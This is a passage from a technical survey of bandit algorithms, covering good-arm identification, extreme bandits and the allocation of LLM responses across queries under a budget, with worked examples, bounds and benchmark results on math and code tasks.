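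Suppose 20 of 100 arms are 0.2 above the threshold and the other 80 are 0.2 below. Sorting them all takes (100/0.2²)·ln(1/δ) = 2,500·ln(1/δ) pulls. To find one good arm, the best choice is j = 20. Confirming that an arm is good takes 25·ln(1/δ) pulls. In the sum for H(20), each good arm contributes 1/0.2² = 25, and each bad arm, which is 0.4 below the good ones, contributes 1/0.4² = 6.25. The total is 500 + 500 = 1,000, and dividing by 20 gives 50. Finding one good arm therefore takes about 25·ln(1/δ) + 50 pulls. At δ = 0.05, that is about 125 pulls, compared with about 7,500 for sorting.

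The 50 can be interpreted as the total contribution of a typical group of five arms. One arm in five is good, so a random group of five contains on average one good arm, which contributes 25, and four bad arms, which contribute 6.25 each, giving 25 + 4 × 6.25 = 50. The bad arms contribute less because the algorithm only has to establish that they are worse than the good one, not that they are below the threshold.

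If only one of the 100 arms were good, the search would have to cover all of them and would take 25·ln(1/δ) + 644 samples. With no good arm, it would take 2,500·ln(1/δ). SEE's older bound uses H(1) regardless of how many arms are good. Its search term is 644 with one good arm and 1,000 with 20, so the guarantee gets worse as good arms become more common.

The minimum over j also shows how the dilemma of confidence depends on δ. Suppose that one of the 20 good arms is 0.4 above the threshold instead of 0.2. Finding that arm takes 6.25·ln(1/δ) + 703 samples, while finding any good arm takes 25·ln(1/δ) + 49. Searching for the best arm therefore takes fewer samples only when δ is below about 10⁻¹⁵. Results about the limit as δ approaches 0 compare only the coefficients of ln(1/δ) and ignore the constants, so they favour searching for the best arm even though it is a poor choice at any ordinary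 error rate.

The algorithm behind the upper bound, PSEEB (Parallel Sequential Exploration Exploitation on Brackets), does not require m or the best j as input. It shuffles the arms once and forms nested groups from the first 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to all K. It runs a separate copy of SEE on each group, giving each copy one pull in turn, and returns the first answer any copy produces. Only the copy with all the arms may return "none". With 100 arms there are eight copies. If 20 arms are good, the group of 16 has only about a 2% chance of containing none of them, so a copy running on one of the smaller groups usually finishes first.

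The logarithmic factors separating the upper and lower bounds can be large in practice. In the example with 100 arms, the logarithms in the upper bound multiply the search term by nearly 5,000, and those in the lower bound divide it by about 9. The proof of the lower bound also requires δ to be below 10⁻⁸. Like LUCB's bound, the guarantee is far too loose for choosing a budget.

*Multi-Objective Good Arm Identification with Bandit Feedback* (Jiang, Hatano and Takimoto, 2025) extends the problem to arms that must pass several thresholds at once. Its algorithm evaluates each arm by its largest shortfall, and the main term of its bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of thresholds. *Pure Exploration for a Good Policy in Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Feedback* (2026) replaces arms with policies, which are rules for choosing a sequence of actions. When a policy above the threshold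 exists, the factor that multiplies ln(1/δ) depends on the length of the sequence and the best policy's gap, but not otherwise on the number of states or actions.

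## Treating each query as an arm

All of the problems so far concern the arms' means. In June 2025, Zuo and Zhu set out a problem with a different goal, which is to get one acceptable response to as many queries in a batch as possible. Each query is an arm, each response to it is a pull, and the reward is the score that a verifier gives the response. Their paper appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026.

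### The allocation problem

Suppose that a batch contains n queries and the budget allows B responses in total. The verifier r scores every response between 0 and 1, and a response counts as correct if its score is at least the score threshold γ. Let cᵢ be the number of responses to query xᵢ, and yᵢⱼ the j-th of them. The problem is then to

maximise (1/n)·Σᵢ 1{maxⱼ r(xᵢ, yᵢⱼ) ≥ γ} subject to Σᵢ cᵢ ≤ B,

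where 1{…} equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The objective is the share of queries whose best score reaches γ. Near misses add nothing to it, and neither does a second correct response to the same query. The algorithm does not have to fix the numbers cᵢ in advance, and can decide after each score which query gets the next response.

Zuo and Zhu assume that the responses to a query are independent and that each is correct with the same probability p. Both assumptions hold almost automatically if every response comes from the same prompt and sampling settings. Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, adds that a single pull can be a whole tree search or chain of self-corrections, as long as each run starts afresh. The assumptions fail when the model sees the error message from its last attempt before trying again.

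They also fail if solving one query helps with another. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation with Evolving In-Context Demonstrations* (2026) exploits this by putting solved queries into the prompts of similar unsolved ones as worked examples. In a preliminary test on 198 difficult science questions, prompts built from similar questions raised coverage with eight responses per question from 85.9% to 87.9%. The gain is only four questions, but it means that pulling one arm can change the pass rate of another, which the bandit model excludes.

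The analysis also assumes that p is strictly between 0 and 1, so every query is solvable in principle. This is a strong assumption for a weak model. In the data that Bae analysed, Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, had no correct answer to 64% of 128 competition problems among its 10,000 stored responses to each.

Every response uses one unit of budget, however long it is. On the hard problem sets in Bae's study, correct responses were typically 300 to 450 characters long and incorrect ones 440 to 650, so counting responses understates the compute used on incorrect ones. Lengths can vary far more with reasoning models. Zuo and Zhu let one such model write up to 38,912 tokens (word fragments) per response, and they also describe a version of their method that counts tokens.

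Their last assumption is that a response scores at least γ if and only if it is correct. Answer keys satisfy this assumption, but learned verifiers satisfy it only approximately. Iyengar gives the verifier one probability of accepting a correct response and another of accepting a wrong one. The second probability matters most on hard queries. If p is 0.02 and the verifier accepts 5% of wrong responses, it will accept more than twice as many wrong responses as correct ones.

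If all the assumptions hold and the numbers cᵢ are fixed in advance, the expected share of solved queries is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^cᵢ. An operator who knew the pass rates pᵢ could maximise this average directly.

### The mean and the maximum

The table compares the allocation problem with the four identification problems from earlier sections.

| Problem | What the user asks | When an arm is finished | What a low mean implies |
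|---|---|---|---|
| Best-arm identification | Which arm has the highest mean? | When it is clearly worse than another arm | The arm is not the answer |
| Thresholding bandit | Which means are above μ₀, and which below? | When its mean is clearly on one side of μ₀ | The arm belongs in the "below" group |
| Good arm identification | Which arms have means of at least μ₀? | When the algorithm has confirmed it as good or bad | The algorithm discards the arm |
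| 1-identification | Is any mean above μ₀, and if so, which? | When it is clearly bad, or when any arm proves good | The arm cannot be the answer |
| Query allocation | Can each query get one response that scores at least γ? | At its first such response | The query probably needs more responses |

A query with a pass rate of 0.02 and an exact verifier is an arm with mean 0.02, which makes it a bad arm for any mean threshold above that. If μ₀ is 0.5, five failures in a row are enough to reject the arm in a single test at the 5% level. This query begins with five failures 90% of the time, so a good-arm algorithm would soon discard it. Yet the query has a 51% chance of being solved within 35 responses and a 95% chance within 149.

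Lowering the mean threshold does not make the two problems equivalent. With μ₀ = 0.01 the query is a good arm, but the divergence bound used for best-arm identification implies that confirming this at δ = 0.05 takes at least about 680 responses on average, while getting a correct response takes 50. The difference is even clearer when μ₀ and a query's pass rate are both exactly 0.5. APT spends nearly its whole budget on this borderline arm, but getting a correct response takes only two attempts on average.

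The two problems require different numbers of pulls because they use samples for different purposes. Determining whether a mean is above or below a threshold takes on the order of 1/Δ² pulls. Getting one success takes 1/p pulls on average and doesn't require an estimate of p.

Zero is the only mean threshold that fits the allocation problem. A query is solvable if its pass rate p is above 0, and a single correct response proves that it is. No number of failures can prove that a query is unsolvable. Even 149 in a row rule out only pass rates of 0.02 or more, at 95% confidence. An algorithm for queries therefore cannot report "none" with the guarantee that 1-identification requires, and can only stop without an answer.

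With a learned verifier, choosing queries by mean score can also favor the wrong one. Suppose that γ is 0.9 and that every response to query A scores 0.6, while each response to query B has a 5% chance of scoring 0.95 and otherwise scores 0.1. A has the higher mean, 0.6 compared with about 0.14, but it will never get an accepted response, while B has a 90% chance of getting one within 45 attempts. The relevant quantity is the probability that a response scores at least γ. Recoding each score as 1 if it reaches γ and 0 otherwise makes that probability the arm's mean, but discards any information in the lower scores.

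The same distinction arises in training. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) contrasts the usual objective, the expected reward of one response, with the expected maximum reward over k responses. When rewards are 0 or 1, the expected maximum equals pass@k.

### Pure exploration or search

Zuo and Zhu call their formulation "pure-exploration-style", and the name is reasonable. The operator does not care about the total score of all the responses, so a bad response uses one unit of budget and does no other harm, like a poor formula in the skin-cream trial. The budget is fixed, and the operator has to sample to learn how difficult each query is. Techniques from pure exploration also carry over, including elimination, confidence bounds and sampling by gap. But Zuo and Zhu say that the objective is fundamentally different, since a standard pure-exploration algorithm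 applied to queries would pick out the easy ones, which the model answers reliably.

The argument against calling this pure exploration is that pure exploration uses samples as evidence for a statement about the arms, whereas here the output is one of the samples. A correct response is useful even if the operator has learned nothing about the query's pass rate. The problem can even be described as reward collection, in which each arm gives a reward of 1 at its first success and nothing afterwards, so the total reward is the number of solved queries. Bubeck and colleagues' conflict between collecting reward and finding the best arm does not arise, because the operator does not have to name an arm at the end.

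Bae treats each query as a deteriorating arm, an option whose value can only fall with use. Suppose that half of the queries have a pass rate of 0.5 and the other half 0.02, and that nobody can tell them apart beforehand. The first response to any query has a 26% chance of being correct. After five failures, the query is almost certainly one of the hard ones, and the next response has a 3.6% chance of being correct. The best policy is always to try the unsolved query whose next response is most likely to be correct, an idea from classical search theory.

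If all the queries look alike at the start, this probability depends only on how many times each has failed. The best policy is therefore round-robin over the unsolved queries, provided that responses are independent and use equal compute, and that the verifier is exact and uses no compute. Sampling reveals which queries are solved and which are probably hard, but it cannot rank two unsolved queries with the same number of failures, because their records are identical.

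With an exact verifier, then, the problem is better described as a search for hidden successes than as pure exploration. Exploration matters more when failed responses differ in informative ways. If ten rejected responses to one query all score close to γ and ten to another all score close to 0, the first query may well be more likely to yield a success, and estimating that likelihood from the scores is exploration in the ordinary sense. How much such estimates help depends on how well the scores predict success.

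### Bandits that seek one large reward

An older bandit problem also replaces the mean with the maximum. Cicirello and Smith introduced it in 2005 as the max K-armed bandit, and it is now often called the extreme bandit problem. *Extreme bandits* (Carpentier and Valko, 2026; originally from 2014) gives the example of finding a compromised computer in a network by looking for the largest burst of outgoing connections. An algorithm's result after T pulls is the largest single reward it has seen on any arm. Its extreme regret is the highest expected maximum that T pulls of any single arm would give, minus the expected value of the algorithm's result.

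The best arm in this sense is often one with a heavy tail, where very large rewards are rare but not negligible. Suppose one arm's rewards exceed x with probability 1/x² for every x above 1, and another's are normal with mean 10 and variance 1. The first arm's mean is only 2, but its expected maximum over 10,000 pulls is about 177, compared with about 14 for the second. Carpentier and Valko point out that heavy-tailed arms often have small means, so classical bandit algorithms tend to neglect them.

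Nishihara, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2015) stress in *No Regret Bound for Extreme Bandits* that the best arm can also depend on the number of pulls. For example, if we treat queries A and B as two sources of scores, A has the higher expected maximum for up to 17 pulls, after which B does.

Pulling a mixture of arms can work better than pulling any one arm repeatedly. In an example from Nishihara and colleagues, the aim is to find the lowest value. One arm always returns 0.5, and the other returns 0 a quarter of the time and 1 otherwise. The expected minimum is 0.5 after two pulls of the first arm, 0.5625 after two pulls of the second, and 0.375 after one pull of each. They also prove that no algorithm can match the best single arm on every problem. For any algorithm, there are problems with K arms where, for some budgets, it needs about K times as many pulls to do as well as that arm.

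Both problems involve maxima, but an extreme bandit takes one maximum over all the arms, whereas query allocation takes a separate maximum for each arm and counts how many reach γ. With 100 queries and an exact verifier, an extreme bandit would achieve the highest possible reward by answering the easiest query once, regardless of the other 99. Nishihara and colleagues note that the usual regret becomes trivial when rewards are bounded, because any algorithm that keeps sampling every arm eventually gets close to the maximum.

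Extreme bandits fit better when there is a single query and the arms are different ways of answering it. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) describes their objective as closely aligned with best-of-N sampling, but notes that most formulations assume many rounds of play, while a model has to answer a single prompt efficiently.

Automated machine learning has a similar structure. In *Put CASH on Bandits*, Rezaei Balef, Vernade and Eggensperger (2025) treat types of model, such as different kinds of decision-tree ensemble, as arms, and each pull tests one more configuration of the chosen type. The user will keep only the best configuration, so the goal is to find the type that contains it rather than the type with the best average. Their algorithm, MaxUCB, adds an exploration bonus to each arm's highest reward so far, whereas UCB adds it to the sample mean.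 They found that rewards in this setting are bounded and cluster near each arm's maximum, unlike the heavy-tailed rewards that earlier algorithms assumed. Verifier scores on hard queries may fit neither pattern, since nearly all of them can be low.

### Other choices of arm

Researchers have also used bandits to choose among prompts, branches of a search tree and attempts at repairing code, as Xing, He and colleagues (2026) note in *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs*. In their own system, BaSE, the arms are ten search trajectories run in parallel. In each trajectory, a model repeatedly revises a candidate solution to a task such as packing circles into a square, and a bandit algorithm decides which trajectory gets the next model call. With 512 calls per run, BaSE improved the average final score by 12.3% over the strongest existing evolutionary method they tested. Only the best solution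 counts, as in an extreme bandit, but each call builds on earlier ones, so a trajectory's rewards do not come from a fixed distribution.

When the arms are whole models, the mean is usually the right criterion again, because the user wants a model that does well on average. In *Which LLM to pick?*, Turrin, Okanovic and colleagues (2026) select among models on a stream of prompts, using up to 71.67% fewer reference answers than competing methods. Every model answers every prompt, and the scarce resource is the reference answer, which scores all the models at once, so this is not quite a bandit problem either. Without a verifier, the candidate answers to a single query can also serve as arms, with each sampled response counting as a vote for one of them.

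## The elimination algorithm for queries and its guarantee

Zuo and Zhu call their basic algorithm Elimination. Like successive elimination, it pulls every remaining arm equally often, but it drops the successful arms. It removes a query as soon as one of that query's responses scores at least γ.

The inputs are n queries, a budget of B responses, a verifier, the score threshold γ and a number K, which here means the number of responses per query in each round, not the number of arms. The algorithm has four steps:

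1. Mark every query as active.
2. For each active query, sample K responses and score them with the verifier.
3. If the best of these scores beats the query's previous best, store that response as the query's answer. If the score is at least γ, remove the query from the active set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the budget runs out or no query is active.

A query that never reaches γ keeps its best-scoring response as its answer. The algorithm calls the verifier once per response, as best-of-N does. As printed, it checks the budget only between rounds, so with 80 active queries and one response left in the budget, it would sample 80 more. To stay within the budget, an implementation has to check it before sampling each response.

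Suppose 100 queries share 1,000 responses, and half of the queries have a pass rate of 50% and half a pass rate of 5%. Uniform allocation gives each query ten responses and solves about 70 queries on average. Elimination with K = 1 and an exact verifier solves the 50 easy queries with about 100 responses, since each takes two on average. The other 900 responses solve about 44 of the hard queries, for a total of about 94. With 500 responses, elimination solves about 70 queries, as many as uniform allocation solves with 1,000.

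Zuo and Zhu use K = 1 by default. A larger K means fewer rounds, which helps when the model can produce many responses in parallel, but the algorithm may waste part of a batch. With K = 4, a query with a 50% pass rate takes 4.3 responses on average instead of 2. The difference is small for a query with a 5% pass rate, which takes 21.6 instead of 20.

### Tokens, streams and majority votes

The version of Zuo and Zhu's algorithm that counts tokens stops when the total reaches a set budget. The queries still take turns, so a query with long responses uses more of the budget at each turn. An operator can limit this by capping the length of each response.

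In the streaming version, queries arrive one at a time, and the algorithm must finish each one before receiving the next. It samples until a response reaches γ or it has generated the maximum number of responses for that query. Without this cap, a single unsolvable query would use up the rest of the budget.

When all the queries are available at once, the budget determines a common cap on responses per query. When the budget runs out, every unsolved query has had the same number of responses, give or take one. That number is about 45 in the example with 1,000 responses. A streaming operator has to choose the cap in advance, and the best choice depends on how hard the coming queries are. Zuo and Zhu search for the best cap among values from 15 to 200.

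The algorithm can also work without a verifier by using majority vote. It then drops a query once a chosen share of the query's responses agree, such as more than half. A single response always agrees with itself, so an implementation needs to collect a minimum number of responses before it drops a query. The agreed answer can still be wrong.

### Rules for choosing the next query

Elimination treats all active queries alike. Zuo and Zhu also propose three rules that pick one active query at a time. In the table, N is the number of responses to a query so far, r̂ is their average score, and λ is a constant that the user sets. H is the entropy of the responses, −Σ q·log q, where q is the share of responses that give a particular answer and the sum covers the distinct answers. It is zero if all the answers are the same and highest if they all differ.

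| Rule | Picks the active query with | Meant to favour | With an exact verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | the highest r̂ + λ/√N | high average scores and few responses | takes turns |
| Gap, as printed | the lowest (γ − r̂)/√N | average scores near γ and few responses | stays with one query |
| Entropy | the highest H + λ/√N | varied answers and few responses | depends on the wrong answers |

With an exact verifier, UCB takes turns among the active queries, just as Elimination does, whatever the value of λ. It is meant to favor the queries that the model is most likely to solve soon, but it can't tell them apart by their scores. A query is active only if all its responses have failed, and each failure scores 0. So r̂ is 0 for every active query, and the query with the fewest responses has the highest λ/√N. Bae found the same in simulations with a version of UCB that uses Bayesian estimates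 of pass rates, which reproduced round-robin exactly when every query started with the same prior.

With a learned verifier, failed responses get different scores, and UCB can divide responses very unevenly among queries. Suppose λ = 1, as in Zuo and Zhu's experiments, and queries A and B have had four responses each, with average scores of 0.6 and 0.2. Their indices are 1.1 and 0.7. If the averages stay the same, A gets about 96 more responses before B gets another. If A's average were above 0.7, B would get no more responses until A reached γ. In the standard UCB rule, the bonus for an arm that isn't pulled grows with the logarithm of the total number of pulls, so every arm is eventually pulled again. The rule for queries has no such factor, so a cap on the responses per query is important, and Zuo and Zhu add one to all three rules.

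The gap rule is meant to adapt APT, the thresholding algorithm, by favouring queries whose average score is close to γ and, among those, the ones with fewer responses. The printed formula instead favours the ones with more responses. APT, introduced by Locatelli and colleagues, picks the arm with the smallest index, which is the estimated gap multiplied by √N, where N is the number of pulls. The index rises as an arm collects pulls, so the algorithm moves on to other arms. Zuo and Zhu multiply the gap by N^(−1/2), so a query's index falls as it collects responses, and the rule becomes more likely to pick it again. Suppose γ is 1 and two queries both average 0.5, one after 4 responses and the other after 16. APT's indices would be 1 and 2, and it would pick the query with 4 responses. The printed indices are 0.25 and 0.125, which favours the query with 16.

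With an exact verifier, the rule as printed keeps sampling the most-sampled query until the model solves it or the query reaches its cap. In the earlier example with 500 responses, the rule without a cap would solve about 46 queries if it took them in random order, while round-robin would solve about 70.

The formula is probably a misprint, although it is the same in the conference version and in Zuo and Zhu's preprint. They report that the gap rule behaves identically to Elimination under an exact verifier. This is true if the rule multiplies by √N, but not if it is applied as printed.

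The entropy rule is the only one of the three that can distinguish between queries with the same number of failed attempts. The idea is that a query is more promising if the model's wrong answers vary than if it keeps giving the same one. However, entropy depends on the sample size, since N responses can have an entropy of at most log N. Zuo and Zhu report average entropies of about 4.3 to 4.5 for 64 responses. With natural logarithms the limit would be 4.16, so they probably use base 2.

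On that basis, with the paper's λ of 3, a query with one response has an index of 3. After two responses the index is 3.12 if the answers differ and 2.12 if they agree, and after four different answers it is 3.5. The rule therefore tends to keep sampling a query as long as new answers appear, and to neglect one whose first two answers agree. The term λ/√N is meant to bring neglected queries back, but it is too small to prevent this, so the rule depends heavily on its cap.

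### How many responses it takes to solve every query

The paper's main theoretical result, Theorem 1, assumes independent responses, pass rates pᵢ above 0 and an exact verifier. Elimination then solves all n queries with probability at least 1 − δ if its budget is

ln(n/δ)·Σᵢ 1/pᵢ.

Uniform allocation needs on the order of n/p_min responses, where p_min is the smallest pass rate, multiplied by a logarithm.

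For a single query with pass rate p, the probability that N responses all fail is (1 − p)^N, which is at most exp(−pN). Setting N to (1/p)·ln(n/δ) makes this bound δ/n. By a union bound, the probability that any of the n queries is still unsolved after its own quota of responses is at most δ, and the quotas add up to the budget above. The algorithm does not need the quotas or the pass rates as input, because it stops sampling each query at its first success. Uniform allocation has to give every query as many responses as the hardest one needs, about ln(1/δ)/p_min, so its total is n times that number.

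Suppose 100 queries have pass rates of 1%, 2% and so on up to 100%. The sum of 1/p is 100 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100), or about 519, while n/p_min is 10,000. At δ = 0.05 the logarithm in the theorem is 7.6, so the guarantee for Elimination requires about 3,940 responses.

The algorithm actually needs far fewer responses. With these pass rates, the total has the same distribution as the number of random draws needed to see each of 100 equally likely coupons, known as the coupon collector's problem. When i coupons are missing, a draw produces a new one with probability i/100, just as a response to the query with pass rate i/100 passes with that probability. The algorithm needs 519 responses on average, and 754 are enough 95% of the time. Uniform allocation needs 303 responses per query for the same 95% chance, or 30,300 in total, which is 40 times as many.

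Much of the excess in the guarantee comes from bounding each query's failure separately. Janson (2017), in *Tail bounds for sums of geometric and exponential variables*, bounds the total waiting time directly. The mean of that total is exactly Σ 1/p, and the probability that it reaches c times its mean is at most e^(1−c). A budget of

(1 + ln(1/δ))·Σᵢ 1/pᵢ

is therefore enough, and the number of queries no longer appears in the logarithm. In the example, this lowers the guaranteed budget to about 2,070. With 10,000 queries, the factor in Theorem 1 would rise from 7.6 to 12.2, while Janson's would stay at 4.0. A sharper bound in the same paper, which also uses the smallest pass rate, gives about 1,150 for the example.

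Zuo and Zhu add that no algorithm can improve on Σ 1/p by more than logarithmic factors. This is correct, but their proof covers only algorithms that give each query a fixed number of responses. It shows that this number must be at least ((1 − p)/p)·ln(1/δ). In an adaptive algorithm such as Elimination, the number varies, because a query that succeeds early leaves more of the budget for the others. In the example, the claimed minimum is about 1,250 responses, but Elimination needs only 754.

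A different argument gives a lower bound on B, the number of responses. Suppose solving a query earns 1/p points, where p is the probability that a single response solves it. A response to an unsolved query then earns 1 point on average, and a response to a solved query earns nothing, so B responses earn at most B points on average under any algorithm. An algorithm that solves every query with probability at least 1 − δ earns at least (1 − δ)·Σ 1/p points on average, so B must be at least that large. In the example, the minimum is about 493.

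### Why the cost is 1/p and not 1/Δ²

Zuo and Zhu write Δ for the pass rate, so their theorem contains Σ 1/Δ, whereas the theory of thresholding bandits has Σ 1/Δ². The symbol Δ has a different meaning in each sum, but the difference in the exponent is not just a matter of notation.

We can treat each query as an arm that the algorithm has to tell apart from an arm with mean 0, so its gap is p. A bound based on Hoeffding's inequality would then contain Σ 1/p², which is about 16,350 in the example instead of 519. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the noisiest possible rewards between 0 and 1, but an arm that rarely returns 1 has a variance of only p(1 − p), or about p. The number of samples needed to detect a gap is roughly proportional to the variance divided by the squared gap, which here is p/p² = 1/p.

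The Kullback-Leibler divergence gives the same result. For arms with means of 0 and p, it is −ln(1 − p), which is close to p when p is small. For means of 0.5 and 0.5 + Δ, it is about 2Δ². When p and Δ are both 0.01, each sample provides about 50 times as much evidence in the first case as in the second.

This advantage depends on an exact verifier, because without one, a single acceptance doesn't prove that the model has solved the query. If the verifier sometimes accepts wrong responses, an arm with no correct responses no longer has a mean of 0.

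### Limits of the guarantee

The proof of Theorem 1 does not depend on the order in which the algorithm samples queries. Any rule that stops sampling a query at its first success needs the same total number of responses to solve every query, so the theorem covers the misprinted gap rule as well as round-robin. Zuo and Zhu extend the guarantee to all their exploration rules for this reason, but the guarantee fails when the number of responses per query is capped. With a cap of 40, a query with a 2% pass rate remains unsolved 45% of the time, even if plenty of budget is left.

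The order in which queries receive responses matters when the budget is too small to solve them all, which is the situation the algorithm is designed for. Suppose the budget is only 100 responses for the 100 queries with pass rates from 1% to 100%. Round-robin gives each query one response and solves about 50, exactly as uniform allocation does. An operator who knew the pass rates would solve about 63 by taking the easiest queries first, and fewer than two by taking the hardest first. The theorem gives the same budget for all three orders, provided they stop on success, but it does not cover the share of queries each solves with a smaller budget.

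The theorem is also uninformative if any pass rate is 0, because the sum is then infinite. Leaving the unsolvable queries out of the sum would not help, since Elimination cannot identify them and keeps sampling them. Suppose that 100 unsolvable queries join the 100 in the example. To have a 95% chance of solving all the others, the algorithm must be allowed 303 rounds, and each unsolvable query uses a response in every round. The total rises from 754 responses to about 31,000, compared with 60,600 for uniform allocation, so Elimination's advantage falls from a factor of 40 to a factor of 2.

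Zuo and Zhu also compare their algorithm with two-stage methods, which first give every query m responses to estimate its difficulty and then divide the rest of the budget according to the results. Their Proposition 1 states that such a method needs a budget of at least the order of

Σᵢ max(m, 1/pᵢ)

to solve every query with high probability, ignoring logarithms. The proof combines two requirements. Every query gets at least m responses in the first stage, and by the argument in Theorem 1 it needs on the order of 1/p in total. With m = 8, the sum in the example is about 1,014, nearly twice the 519 for Elimination. The difference comes from easy queries, which often succeed at the first or second attempt but still get eight responses.

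The proposition therefore assumes that the first stage keeps sampling queries after the model has solved them, which is unnecessary with an exact verifier. If both stages stop sampling a query at its first success, a two-stage method needs the same total number of samples as Elimination to solve every query. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation with Evolving In-Context Demonstrations* describes a first stage that drops a query once one of its responses is correct, but the paper's pseudocode still samples every query in every warm-up round.

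A two-stage method also wastes responses if it fixes how many each query gets in the second stage and cannot stop early. It has to set aside 29 responses for a 95% chance of solving a query with a 10% pass rate, whereas a method that stops at the first success uses ten on average.

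## What the experiments on math and code found

Theorem 1 gives a budget large enough to solve every query. In their experiments, Zuo and Zhu fixed the budget, as an operator would, and measured how many queries each method solved.

### Benchmarks, models and baselines

MATH-500 contains 500 competition mathematics questions, and AIME25 contains the 30 questions from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Zuo and Zhu took 479 execution tasks from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. In each task, the model reads a short Python function and an input and must predict the output.

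The experiments used Llama-3.2-1B (the smallest model, with about a billion parameters), Llama-3.1-8B, two small reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and Qwen3-4B) and Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. The average budget was 1 to 4 responses per query for Gemini, which answers about 90% of MATH-500 questions correctly with very few attempts, and 4, 8, 16 or 32 for the other models. Each result is an average over four runs.

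Zuo and Zhu compared elimination with uniform allocation on all three benchmarks. On MATH-500 only, they also compared it with a two-stage method that used 25%, 50% or 75% of the budget in its first stage, and they report the best of the three settings.

Zuo and Zhu used different verifiers for different benchmarks. LiveCodeBench has an exact verifier. On MATH-500, they used both the answer key and a learned verifier. The learned verifier was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a reward model that scores each step of a solution, for the Llama models, and a stronger Gemini model acting as judge for Gemini. On AIME25, they mainly used majority agreement.

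### Coverage

Elimination raised coverage by up to 11.10 percentage points on MATH-500 (Llama-3.1-8B, average budget 8), 10.82 points on AIME25 (Qwen3-4B, budget 16) and 11.23 points on LiveCodeBench (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, budget 4). The AIME25 gain is about three more questions solved per run. The two Llama models gained 6.47 and 7.41 points on LiveCodeBench at the budgets that Zuo and Zhu highlight. Uniform allocation typically needed two to four times as many responses to match elimination's coverage.

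The table gives the LiveCodeBench coverage of the DeepSeek model at each average budget.

| Method | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform allocation | 73.43% | 81.05% | 86.01% | 89.87% |
| Elimination | 84.66% | 91.02% | 94.00% | 94.00% |
| Elimination, same number of tokens | 84.50% | 91.65% | 94.00% | 94.00% |

For the last row, Zuo and Zhu limited elimination to the total number of tokens that uniform allocation generated, to test whether elimination does better only because its responses are longer. Elimination still raised coverage on this benchmark from 73.43% to 84.50% at an average budget of 4, so longer responses are not the only reason for its advantage here.

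Elimination's coverage levels off at 94%. Doubling the average budget from 16 to 32 does not raise it, even though this makes more than 260 additional responses available for each of the roughly 29 unsolved questions.

### Why coverage rises

With an exact verifier, elimination differs from uniform allocation only in that it stops sampling a query once the model has solved it. In this comparison the algorithm makes no estimate of difficulty beyond noting which queries are solved, although Zuo and Zhu describe their algorithms as estimating difficulty on the fly. The gain therefore comes from stopping on success, not from choosing well among unsolved queries.

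If each unsolved query has had N responses when the budget runs out, elimination's coverage is the same as uniform allocation would achieve with N responses for every query. In the table, elimination reaches 84.66% coverage with an average of 4 responses per query, which is between the uniform results for 8 and 16. Interpolating between those results gives an N of about 13. Elimination can give each hard query about 13 responses while averaging 4 because the easy queries drop out early.

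Zuo and Zhu also measured how many responses each type of question received when Llama-3.2-1B answered MATH-500 with an average budget of 32 responses per question. With the answer key as verifier, easy questions, which the model could solve within 32 responses, received 6.53 on average, and hard questions, which it could not, received 85.14. These averages imply about 338 easy questions and 162 hard ones. Stopping early on the easy questions freed about 8,600 responses, which gave each hard question about 53 more.

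Other results fit this explanation. UCB behaved identically to elimination on LiveCodeBench. On the hardest MATH-500 questions, where the model rarely succeeds and stopping therefore saves little, elimination did about as well as uniform allocation. Bae concludes that when a verifier is available, the baseline to beat is round-robin over unsolved queries, which is equivalent to elimination with K = 1.

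The gain is still worth having, and an operator with an exact verifier can get it with a simple loop that moves on after each success. But such verifiers exist only for some tasks, such as code that comes with tests and formal proofs that a proof checker can verify. For ordinary mathematics questions, anyone who had the answer key would not need the model's answer. Here the key stands in for a perfect verifier, so the coverage gain shows how much such a verifier would help.

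As with the mathematics questions, checking a response to a LiveCodeBench task requires the correct answer, because the way to check a predicted output is to run the function, which produces the actual output. The tasks are a convenient test of allocation but not an example of practical use. In practice, developers have answer keys when they train or evaluate models on questions with known answers, which are the uses Bae has in mind.

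### Accuracy with a learned verifier

Without an answer key, the operator needs a learned verifier to decide when to stop and which final answer to select. The next table gives results for Llama-3.2-1B on MATH-500 with the reward model, again by average budget.

| Measure and method | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, uniform | 41.80% | 50.75% | 59.60% | 68.80% |
| Coverage, elimination | 43.70% | 53.75% | 63.45% | 71.45% |
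| Coverage, elimination with same tokens | 42.70% | 52.10% | 60.90% | 69.95% |
| Accuracy, uniform | 35.00% | 40.70% | 46.45% | 49.45% |
| Accuracy, elimination | 37.15% | 43.70% | 48.90% | 52.60% |
| Accuracy, elimination with same tokens | 36.50% | 42.60% | 48.05% | 51.85% |
| Accuracy, streaming elimination | 36.55% | 43.10% | 48.55% | 52.20% |

At an average budget of 16, elimination raises accuracy by about 2.5 points. For Llama-3.1-8B the gain is 1.4 points, from 66.56% to 67.96%, or seven questions out of 500. These gains are small, but elimination was more accurate at all four budgets for both models, which is fairly good evidence that it helps.

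Gains in absolute points are safer to use than the relative gains Zuo and Zhu report. They describe the 2.5-point gain as 7.37% relative, which would imply an accuracy of about 34% for uniform allocation, but their table gives 46.45%. Their relative figure for Llama-3.1-8B has the same inconsistency.

Most of the coverage gain disappears when the reward model replaces the answer key. For Llama-3.2-1B at an average budget of 16, elimination adds 10.70 points of coverage with the answer key and 3.85 with the reward model. One reason is that the reward model often fails to give a correct response the full score that elimination requires, so the algorithm keeps sampling questions that the model has already solved. At an average budget of 32, the easy questions received 23.11 responses each with the reward model, compared with 6.53 with the key. Only about a third of the saving remained. (Reward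 models also accept wrong answers, which is a separate problem.)

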